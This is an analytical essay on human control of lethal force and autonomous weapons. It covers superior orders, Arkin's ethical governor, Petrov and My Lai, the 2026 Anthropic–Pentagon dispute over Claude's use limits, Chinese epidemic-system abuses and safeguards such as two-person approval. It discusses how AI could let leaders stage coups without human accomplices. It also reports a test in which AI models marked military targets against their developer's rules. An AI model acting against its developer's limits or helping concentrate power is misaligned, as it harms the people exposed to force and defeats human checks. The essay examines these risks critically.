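On 17 April 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar in Afghanistan. A controller told him to hold fire. He declared that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a bomb, killing four Canadian soldiers who were on a training exercise. The US Air Force later found him guilty of dereliction of duty.

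On 1 September 1983, the Soviet fighter pilot Gennady Osipovich followed orders and shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. He later said in interviews that he had seen its two rows of windows and recognised it as a civilian type, but did not tell his controllers because they had not asked.

The statute of the International Criminal Court allows a defence of superior orders only in narrow conditions, and never where the order was manifestly unlawful. This rule may deter some people, but a court acts only after people have been killed.

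Still, the argument's conclusion is too strong. Even a bad approver can be prosecuted and might testify against whoever gave the order. Anyone giving a criminal order must also find somebody willing to carry it out. The rule gives the least protection when the same commander chooses the approvers, issues the orders and keeps the records.

### Whether machines would break the law less often

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot feels no fear or anger and does not want revenge. It does not have to shoot first to save itself, so its designers can make it wait until a threat is certain. It could also report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned use of force against the law and the rules of engagement and block any that broke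 them. He claims only that such a robot might commit fewer violations than people do, not that it would be perfect.

For evidence about people, he cites a US Army mental-health team's survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006.

| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
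| Would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 9% | 12% |
| Had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 4% | 7% |

Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as the others to report mistreating noncombatants.

These numbers show that a human presence does not guarantee humane conduct. They are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because the survey did not compare soldiers with machines or measure unlawful killings. Respondents who did not agree that they would report a comrade may have been undecided. Soldiers kick people and break property during patrols and house searches, which loitering munitions do not carry out. Respondents may also have hidden their worst acts, even though the survey was anonymous.

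Another reply is that soldiers sometimes hold back out of pity, even when the rules would let them fire. A governor can block only what its designers described in advance, and software that cannot recognise surrender will not block an attack on someone surrendering. Arkin accepts that current machines fall short of the standard and has supported a moratorium until they meet it, but not a permanent ban.

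An army could also get many of his benefits without letting the machine fire by itself. Suppose a soldier would wrongly approve 20 per cent of unlawful attacks and the governor would wrongly allow 10 per cent. If an attack needs approval from both and their mistakes are independent, only 2 per cent of unlawful attacks get through. If both make mistakes on the same attacks, the figure could be as high as 10 per cent, the same as with the governor alone. Automation bias makes shared mistakes more likely.

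Arkin's argument is strongest when a decent commander has a vengeful operator, since a machine that follows lawful orders removes the operator's chance to commit a crime. If the commander is the criminal, the machine's obedience becomes dangerous, because someone with authority over the software can widen the target profile or remove the governor, and no operator is left to object.

### Petrov and Thompson

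Stanislav Petrov is one of the two usual examples of what a person in the loop can add. He was on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Korean airliner was lost, when the satellite system signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later admitted that he had not been certain. Sunlight reflected from high clouds probably caused the false alarm.

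Another officer might well have reported an attack. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers, taught to give and obey orders, whereas he had a civilian education. But he had no authority to launch missiles, so his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, and radar would still have shown nothing. He removed a serious danger, although nobody can say how likely a war would have been without him.

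On 16 March 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw American soldiers killing civilians in the South Vietnamese village of My Lai. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers. He then persuaded other pilots to fly the villagers out. His reports helped bring about an order to stop the killing. By then the soldiers had killed 347 people according to the American count, or 504 according to the Vietnamese one.

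The actions of about a hundred other soldiers at My Lai are some evidence of what different people would have done. Some took part in the killing and a few refused to shoot, but the refusals did not stop the others. A military court convicted only one man, Lieutenant William Calley.

Both men needed more than courage. Petrov knew the warning system well enough to doubt it. Thompson could see much of the village, had the support of his armed crew, and did not answer to the company commander on the ground. A modern approver who sees one cropped image and has no contact with anyone outside the unit would struggle to do what Thompson did, however brave they were.

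These cases are also famous because the refusals were right. An officer who dismissed a real warning would be remembered very differently. Two selected cases cannot show how often refusal prevents harm, and Osipovich's silence, in the same month as Petrov's decision, is an example of a human in the loop failing to prevent it.

### When an order needs fewer people

The need for accomplices makes massacres harder and limits what a government can do to its own citizens. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this limit, because leaders who can replace soldiers and officials with machines no longer need those people's consent. The machines would not have to replace a whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups.

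A simple calculation shows why numbers could matter. Suppose an unlawful order needs *n* people and each has an independent probability *p* of refusing. The chance that everyone obeys is:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, ten people will all obey about 60 per cent of the time, and a hundred will all obey only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

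Real people influence one another, so the true figures could be much higher or lower. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level. When two other participants, secretly actors, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 did so. When the volunteer had only a supporting task and someone else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. These results suggest that people are more likely to refuse when they see others refuse, and more likely to comply when the work is divided, which is a concern for any system of shared control. Researchers still dispute how far the results apply outside the laboratory.

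A single refusal may also achieve little. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in without him. The outcome was more encouraging in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the troops moved slowly, and legislators voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively. An autonomous force would not have moved slowly unless someone had designed it to.

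Today's weapons probably could not replace the soldiers in a coup, because drones need people to load, repair and transport them, and a government needs people to guard buildings and arrest opponents. Armed drones could still kill or frighten a crowd, which requires much less. The technicians who load them may not know the target, so they have less chance to refuse than a soldier facing the crowd. Davidson and his colleagues are making a forecast, and no group has yet taken power with autonomous weapons. But they are right that when a coup needs fewer people, fewer people have the chance to refuse to take part.

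An approval rule limits a leader's power only if it requires enough different people to approve. If one loyal officer can approve a thousand attacks, the leader needs only one accomplice. Drafters worried about concentrated power should therefore count the independent people who must agree to an operation, as well as the approvals.

### Whether a supplier belongs in the loop

Suppliers can refuse too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven. Google chose not to renew the contract, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. A larger dispute began in 2026 when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude AI models in fully autonomous weapons.

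Claude has served American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

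Anthropic was not refusing military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), its chief executive, wrote that the company had been the first frontier AI developer on the government's classified networks. A copy of the same text, *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, says that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that current frontier models are not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic offered to help improve their reliability, and says the Pentagon did not accept. Amodei accepts that the military makes operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him describing the exceptions as limits on "high-level usage areas".

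The Pentagon holds that private companies should not constrain military action. The government also argued that the restrictions could leave commanders unsure what Claude would do and could disable systems during an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a company's directors, and a commander who discovers a tool's limits in the middle of a battle may lose people.

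How far Anthropic was in the loop depends on what it could do and when. A contract can set limits in advance by excluding certain uses. But according to the evidence before the California court, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it, so it had no veto during an operation.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. If his account is accurate, the company would have been in the loop for those exceptions, in something close to an approval role. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other restriction on the operational chain. Such a call would have been a poor safeguard, because company staff could not have seen the target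 or checked the intelligence, and might have had only minutes to answer.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In March the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to Washington Post reporting cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

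Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority found that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might fail to act. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

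The courts' findings about Anthropic's power are easier to reconcile than their rulings, because a supplier can influence what a model will refuse while training it and still be unable to intervene once the customer has it. The Pentagon already tests each model before use, which can reduce the uncertainty about what it will refuse, though no test covers every situation in a war.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

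Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that in September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a broader objection than the original dispute over two uses.

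OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon has accepted a similar limit from another supplier, though the wording may differ in ways that matter. A company's models also may not follow its written limits. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that in a test by the evaluation firm Vals AI, Anthropic's models often marked military targets in images despite the company's rules on targeting, and that Anthropic called the results "not acceptable".

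A supplier is well placed to say where its product is unreliable, and it should do so in writing before delivery so that commanders can plan around the limits. It is not in a good position to approve individual attacks. Its refusal to allow a particular use is also a weak substitute for law, because a government can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A state that wants to keep AI models out of fully autonomous weapons has to bind its own forces with a rule that applies whichever company they buy from.

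## What epidemic-prevention systems show about careless and abusive officials

A rule that binds a state's own forces still depends on the officials who apply it, and armies publish little about how those officials behave. The public record on epidemic-prevention systems is fuller. Like targeting systems, they collect reports, sort people or cases into categories and trigger forceful measures, and officials check or decide at particular steps. In three Chinese cases, people at those steps defeated the system's purpose. Officials in Wuhan reportedly withheld reports, hospital staff in Xi'an followed a rule carelessly, and officials in Zhengzhou used a health measure against people who had lost access to their savings.

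### Wuhan: an alarm that local officials could hold back

The SARS epidemic of 2002–03 killed 774 people worldwide, and local leaders' reluctance to share bad news slowed China's response. To prevent a repeat, China built a national reporting network, which began operating in 2004. In the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), puts the network's cost at 730 million yuan.

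When a hospital enters a patient's details online, the report should reach China CDC's headquarters in Beijing within hours. A team there monitors the reports day and night, according to Good Authority's *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020). Doctors could log patients who did not respond to the usual treatment as having "pneumonia of unknown etiology", or unknown cause, so that the network could detect unidentified diseases. Hospitals had two hours to report serious diseases of unknown cause, according to *Status and Challenges of Public Health Emergency Management in China*.

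The network was meant to prevent local politics from interfering with reports, but a person still had to enter each case. In theory, doctors could do this themselves. But according to a 2020 New York Times investigation carried by the NZ Herald, hospitals had come to defer to local health officials, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders. This allowed those officials to stop reports.

The Times investigation and the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology written for the US Congress, give these dates:

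| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | Zhang Jixian, a Wuhan doctor, reports three members of one family with unexplained pneumonia; her hospital tells the district disease-control office |
| 30 December | Local offices have counted 25 cases; the city health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices, and somebody leaks each within 12 minutes |
| 31 December | Beijing sends experts; Wuhan makes its first public statement, giving 27 cases |
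| 3 January 2020 | Hospitals enter some of the first cases in the network; police reprimand Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned former classmates online |
| 11 January | Wuhan lowers its total from 59 cases to 41, where it stays until 16 January |
| 20 January | Chinese authorities publicly confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | Wuhan stops public transport and bars residents from leaving |

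China CDC's director, Gao Fu, learned of the outbreak on 30 December from notices circulating in group chats. He phoned the head of Wuhan's disease-control centre and found that cases were already well above the reporting threshold, according to Good Authority. Nine months earlier he had said he was "very confident" that SARS would not recur, because the network would catch it.

Local officials continued to limit reports after Beijing became involved. A leaked hospital document describes a district official telling the doctor in charge of reporting to wait for notice from superiors. The city counted only patients who had been to a particular seafood market or had close contact with a patient who had. This left out patients with no link to the market, whose infections were some of the best evidence that the virus was spreading between people.

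Officials dispute who decided to hold back the reports. Authorities in Wuhan and Hubei, the surrounding province, said they passed the information to Beijing promptly at the end of December. China CDC's deputy director said hospitals and officials had not activated the direct reporting system that quickly. Wuhan's mayor said the law stopped him from releasing information without permission from above. That could explain why he did not tell the public, but not why the network in Beijing showed nothing. The Congressional Research Service concluded in May 2020 that it was still unclear who was responsible.

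The motive is also uncertain. A virologist at China CDC thought that Wuhan's leaders expected the outbreak to fade, as small outbreaks of bird flu had. Some doctors said they did not know how to report the early cases, and a commentary in Sixth Tone blames China CDC's lack of authority and money. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, puts more weight on politics. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026), he argues that China had the laboratories, data and experience to respond, but that officials answered to local governments and put stability before warning the public. These explanations are compatible, since an official who hopes an outbreak will fade has an extra reason not to report it.

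Officials in Beijing were at fault as well as those in Wuhan. The Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) uses internal documents to show that national officials privately recognised a likely pandemic on 14 January but did not warn the public until 20 January. By then, more than 3,000 people had caught the virus, according to later data cited in the San Mateo Daily Journal. A network that local officials could not block would have alerted Beijing sooner but would not have forced it to tell anyone.

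The Chinese state's own inquiry into the treatment of Li Wenliang, who died of COVID-19 in February 2020, found that police had followed irregular procedures and "issued an inappropriate reprimand", as Caixin (2020) reported. That finding is hard to reconcile with the National Health Commission's (2025) claim that China was open and transparent about the outbreak. One deputy police chief received a demerit and one officer an admonition, according to Taiwan News. The Communist Party also removed the party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan, but Wuhan's mayor and the head of its health commission were still in office in May 2020.

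### Xi'an: a test result four hours too old

During Xi'an's lockdown in January 2022, patients needed a negative Covid test from the previous 48 hours to enter a hospital. The rule was meant to keep infected people out of the wards. Staff at the entrance could look at the patient as well as the test result, and their managers could allow exceptions for emergencies.

On 1 January a woman who was eight months pregnant had abdominal pains and contacted the police. Shine's *Officials punished after woman miscarries due to delayed treatment* reports that she reached Xi'an Gaoxin Hospital at about eight in the evening. Staff refused to admit her because her test had expired. Lin (2022) reports in *Xi’an Hospital Operator’s Shares Dive After Medical Scandals* that it was four hours too old. She waited outside for almost two hours, bled heavily and lost the baby.

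After her niece described this online, the provincial and city health authorities investigated. According to the Associated Press, the city government announced on 6 January that it had suspended the hospital's general manager and dismissed the heads of the outpatient and medical departments. It also punished a local health commission director. Liu Shunzhi, head of the city's health commission, bowed in apology at a news conference. Zheng (2022), in *Hospital apologizes to woman after miscarriage*, reports that he told the hospital to apologise and pay compensation for failing to serve patients with special needs during the epidemic.

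Whoever turned her away was in the loop, but a turnstile that read test certificates could have done the same thing. The Israeli officers described a similar check when they said they mainly confirmed that a target was male. In both accounts, a person checks one item on a list that omits the facts that should change the decision.

The authorities penalized the hospital for the miscarriage, but the rule and the pressure behind it may have mattered as much as the hospital's failure. The South China Morning Post reported that another Xi'an hospital refused to admit a man with a heart attack, who died, and that the authorities ordered both hospitals to close temporarily. Staff may have feared being punished for admitting an infected patient more than for turning away a sick one. More careful staff would help only if they could make an exception without risking their jobs.

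### Zhengzhou: red codes for bank depositors

China's health code was a colour on a person's phone that showed how likely they were to be infected. Residents scanned a code at each public place they visited. Green let them in, and red barred them from public places and public transport (Fortune, 2022). Software normally assigned the colour, but officials in a city's epidemic command centre could have it changed.

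Four rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals in April 2022, and depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. In June their health codes turned red, although the authorities classed no part of the city as risky. The local discipline watchdog announced on 22 June that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. Only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou. Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) gives a less precise figure of "thousands".

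China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that Feng Xianbin, who ran the "social governance" department of the city's epidemic command centre, made the decision with his deputy, Zhang Linlin. Feng was also a senior official in the party body that oversees the city's police and courts, and Zhang led the city's Communist Youth League. They told a manager at a city data company and two officials responsible for social stability and managing the health codes to carry it out.

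All five were punished. Feng lost his party title and his post, and Zhang was demoted, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. The investigators, who belonged to the same city's party organisation, said that the two had acted "without authorization". That may be true, but the organisation had a reason to confine the blame to these five. In July Sixth Tone reported that depositors were seeing red codes again.

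Once the codes were wrong, the system worked as designed. A guard at a railway station would have seen a red code, turned the depositor away and believed he was preventing infection. Checking every passenger carefully would not have helped, because the false information was in the database and the guard could not see who had put it there.

Carrying out the order also took only three people. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, all three would obey about 86 per cent of the time. Without the codes, stopping more than a thousand people would have taken many police officers, who would have known they were blocking a protest.

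### Singapore: police use of contact-tracing data

Officials can also use an epidemic system for another purpose in a country with elections, courts and a parliamentary opposition. Singapore has all three, though one party has governed it since 1959. In 2020 the government introduced TraceTogether, a phone app that recorded which other users had been nearby so that health officials could trace an infected person's contacts. Several ministers promised that the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

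The police could nevertheless order the release of any data under the Criminal Procedure Code. They asked for TraceTogether data when investigating the death of Tay Rui Hao, a 38-year-old who was stabbed while jogging in May 2020. Mothership (2021) reports that they got nothing from the suspect's phone because he had not installed the app. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* says this was the only time they had asked.

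The public learned of the power on 4 January 2021, when a minister of state confirmed it in reply to a question from a member of parliament (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, said he had forgotten about the Code when he gave his assurances. In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition speaker asked why months had passed without anyone else in the government correcting him.

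In February parliament limited police access to contact-tracing data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) added that only officers of inspector rank or above could ask for the data, and that the police's Criminal Investigation Department had to approve each request.

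This was much less serious than Zhengzhou. The police acted lawfully, were investigating a murder and are not known to have harmed anybody with the data. The government also had a reasonable argument that investigators should not have to ignore evidence of a killing. But the ministers' promise did not bind the police, because an older law already gave them access. A defence minister's promise that a targeting database will list only enemy fighters would have the same weakness if another law let the police or border guards use the database.

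### People who corrected the software

People in the same Chinese disease-control system have also caught a great many false alarms. Since 2008, software has searched reported cases for unusual rises and texted staff in the affected county. *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2014) examined how this worked for that common childhood infection between May 2010 and April 2012.

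Once a day, the software compared each county's new cases with the average for seven earlier days, allowing for normal variation. If the rise passed a set threshold, the software sent a signal. A staff member then looked at the cases, contacted clinics if necessary and decided whether to investigate on site.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Automatic signals | 106,005 |
| Signals that staff thought worth a field investigation | 2,361 (2.2%) |
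| Outbreaks confirmed | 573 |

There was about one confirmed outbreak for every 185 signals, though this ratio is rough because one outbreak can produce several signals. Among the signals that staff chose to investigate, there was one for every four, so the staff had removed most of the false alarms. They recorded their first verdict within 24 hours for 89.5 per cent of the signals. Health workers also confirmed 45 outbreaks that the software had missed.

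The study probably makes the staff look somewhat better than they were, because they did not investigate dismissed signals in the field, and some of those may have been real outbreaks. Li and colleagues also measured the software against outbreaks reported by local health departments, and acknowledge that some outbreaks probably went unrecorded. They warn that so many false signals hurt morale and add to the workload, which could make the checks worse over time.

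Still, these results and the Wuhan failure come from the same profession and much the same institutions. Staff checking hand, foot and mouth disease had a day to decide and could get information that the software lacked. They also had little to fear from either answer, because the disease is common and a small kindergarten outbreak does not embarrass senior officials. In Wuhan, an honest report could have embarrassed the city's leaders during their annual political meetings. The comparison suggests that people correct a machine well when they have time, independent information and no reason to fear what they find.

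### How far the comparison with weapons holds

The three faults have plausible counterparts in targeting, and requiring a person to approve each attack deals poorly with all of them.

| Fault | Epidemic case | Counterpart in targeting | What an approval rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Officials hold back reports of a new disease | A unit does not report that its software mistakes buses for army trucks | Little, because approvers never hear of the fault |
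| Carelessness | Staff refuse a woman in an emergency over an expired test | An officer approves a high match score and overlooks the ambulance beside the target | Little, because the careless person is the approver |
| Abuse | Officials turn protesters' codes red | An official adds a political opponent to a list of militants | Helps only if the approver can see why the name is there |

Discretion is the most direct similarity between epidemic-prevention systems and autonomous weapons. Someone had to choose whether to enter a case, admit a patient or change a colour, just as someone chooses whether to nominate a target or widen a search area. Both also involve pressure from superiors, which is probably stronger in an army, where harmful soldiers and commanders can also use that pressure for their own ends.

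These faults are likely to last longer in targeting than in epidemic prevention, because targeting is more secret. Leaked notices exposed the outbreak in Wuhan, a relative's post exposed the hospital in Xi'an, depositors complained publicly about their codes, and a parliamentary question revealed the police power in Singapore. A target list is classified, the people on it usually do not know they are listed, and those killed in a strike cannot complain that somebody entered their names falsely.

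Epidemic-prevention measures are much easier to reverse than attacks by weapons. An official can turn a red health code green again in minutes, and a needless visit to a kindergarten wastes an afternoon. Health authorities can therefore accept software that raises far more false alarms than true ones. The same software would be intolerable in a weapon that attacked on every signal, though it could be acceptable in a decision-support system if people really examined each proposal. This difference applies to the measures officials took but not to every mistake they made, since the deaths from Covid and the miscarriage in Xi'an were irreversible.

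In Wuhan the virus spread while officials did nothing, but under an approval rule, an attack can't go ahead if the officer does nothing, so the Wuhan outbreak is poor evidence against requiring approval. It is better evidence about the reports that approvers and commanders depend on, such as an analyst's doubt about an address or a crew's account of a weapon that hit the wrong thing.

The epidemic cases also unfolded slowly. Officials in Wuhan had weeks to change their minds, and the staff in Xi'an had almost two hours. The crew of a ship's gun may have 30 seconds, which is too little time for anyone outside the ship to notice a bad decision and object. The comparison with epidemics fits target lists that analysts build over weeks much better than it fits a gun in automatic mode.

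Military law could make soldiers less willing to object, because they can face a court martial for refusing a lawful order, a risk that a data-company manager in Zhengzhou did not face. But it could also make objecting easier, because soldiers can cite their duty to refuse plainly criminal orders or turn to a legal adviser.

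## Guarding against a careless or malicious person

Approval alone is a weak safeguard against withheld information, carelessness and abuse, so a drafter has to add others. The table lists eight, roughly in the order a government would set them up.

| Safeguard | Mainly addresses | How it usually fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and training | Carelessness, abuse | Supervisors keep their doubts out of the file | The programme never disqualifies anyone |
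| Separate roles | Withholding, abuse | One commander controls everyone's career | Reviewers see only what the proposers send them |
| Two-person approval | Carelessness, abuse | Both people trust the same bad evidence | Both miss the same planted errors |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Abuse | The order looks lawful on the operator's screen | Objectors lose their posts |
| Independent legal advice | Carelessness, abuse | Leaders replace or bypass the lawyers | Written objections stop |
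| Machine-side limits | Carelessness, abuse | The software misreads the scene, or somebody changes its settings | Settings change without a matching order |
| Protected records | Withholding, abuse | People make the real decision by telephone | Entries are missing or contradict other evidence |
| Outside investigation | Withholding, abuse | Investigators need the army's consent | Nobody answers their recommendations |

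### Choosing the people and dividing the work

Nuclear custody has some of the strictest personnel rules. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the screening of people who handle nuclear weapons includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel file and an interview. An official must certify each person, and periodic evaluations follow.

Screening cannot catch every careless or malicious person. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Supervisors may also fail to report warning signs they notice. Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Colleagues had worried about his extremist statements, but his official evaluations praised him.

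Some evidence suggests that ethics training can reduce misconduct by soldiers. Christopher Warner and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2011 on ethics training for a US Army brigade in Iraq. The share of soldiers who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 14 per cent before the training to 5 per cent after it, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group and relied on soldiers' own accounts, so the real effect may be smaller.

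Even well-chosen people should not check their own work. One person should propose a target, another approve it and a third review the decision afterwards, with direct access to the raw reports. In Zhengzhou, by contrast, the officials who wanted to stop bank depositors could also order the false health codes. The separation is only nominal if the same commander decides all three people's promotions.

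The software needs an independent reviewer too. DiNapoli points out that many AI tools for developing targets fall outside the formal legal reviews that states conduct on new weapons. Unless a rule requires an independent review, the team that sets a tool's confidence threshold may be the only one to examine the tool.

### Two-person approval

The American rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. Designers can also enforce the rule physically. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule* that the launch switches of the Titan II missile were too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once.

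A two-key system requires two people, but they may not each make their own judgement. Suppose 1,000 bad attacks reach two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent. If their failures are independent, the first reviewer misses 100 attacks and the second misses 10 of those, so 1 per cent of the bad attacks go ahead.

If half of each reviewer's failures have a common cause, 50 attacks fool both reviewers. Each reviewer also misses 50 of the other 950 for separate reasons, and about 3 of those misses coincide (950 × 50/950 × 50/950). About 53 of the 1,000 attacks therefore go ahead, or roughly 5 per cent.

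| Reviewers who must approve | Bad attacks that go ahead, independent failures | Bad attacks that go ahead, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10 | 53 |
| Three | 1 | 50 |

When reviewers fail for the same reason, adding a third prevents almost no further failures. Removing the common cause helps much more. If reviewers shared only a fifth of their failures, two of them would let through about 27 bad attacks.

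Reviewers fail together when they look at the same misleading screen, rely on the same informant or fear the same superior. A second reviewer may also see the first's answer and follow it, or each may assume that the other has checked. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. Several teams should have inspected the missiles, but they skipped the check or did only part of it. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and nobody realised for about a day and a half that the warheads were missing.

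Nuclear engineers deal with the same problem when they design warheads. The Department of Defense explains that a warhead typically has two electronic locks that open to different signal patterns, so a flaw in one does not defeat the other. Similarly, a military can give the second human reviewer different sources and hide the first reviewer's answer until both have decided. An inspector can look for shared failures by planting errors and counting how many both reviewers miss. If each reviewer misses 10 of 100 planted errors and their misses are independent, there should be about one error that both miss. Five or more shared misses would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 such tests.

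Two-person approval also guards against malice, as long as the commander does not choose the pair. If 1 per cent of a large pool of officers would approve an unlawful attack, about one in 10,000 randomly assigned pairs would consist of two such officers, but a commander who knows who they are could pair them every time.

The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons does not guard against abuse by the president, who has sole authority to order their use. It restrains only those below the president. To guard against abuse by a political leader, a human control requirement has to include approval from someone the leader cannot quickly dismiss.

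### Refusing an order

Soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that are plainly criminal. In October 1956, Israeli border police in Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly 50 Arab citizens who were coming home after a curfew they had not heard about. An Israeli military court held that a "black flag" flies over such an order, meaning anyone can see it is unlawful. Commanders in other villages had received the same order but let people return home.

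Most orders are harder to judge. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, according to *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law* (Maurer, 2025). Obeying a doubtful order is safer for a soldier than refusing it, because a soldier who obeys usually has a defence in court, while one who refuses risks a conviction if the order turns out to be lawful.

Software can hide every sign that an order is manifestly unlawful. The police at Kafr Qasim could see that they were shooting at people coming home from work, but an operator who receives only a name and coordinates cannot tell whether an official added the person to the target list out of political spite. The display should therefore show who nominated the target, why, and on what evidence.

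A rule can also let an operator with a specific doubt pause the attack instead of refusing the order, and refer the decision to an officer outside the chain of command. The operator would face no penalty unless the referral was dishonest, and would not have to decide alone, within minutes, whether to commit what may be a crime.

### Military lawyers and the 2025 dismissals

A legal adviser can stop a careless order before it goes out and can warn a commander that a planned attack is criminal. Maurer, a retired US Army lawyer, explains that the same adviser is much less useful to whoever receives the order, because the adviser's client is the Department of Defense, not the individual commander. Advising someone to disobey could also make the lawyer a party to the offence. Military defence lawyers can't help at that point either, because regulations let them help only after the authorities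 have begun proceedings. No law requires lawyers at tactical headquarters, so a defence secretary could remove them by directive.

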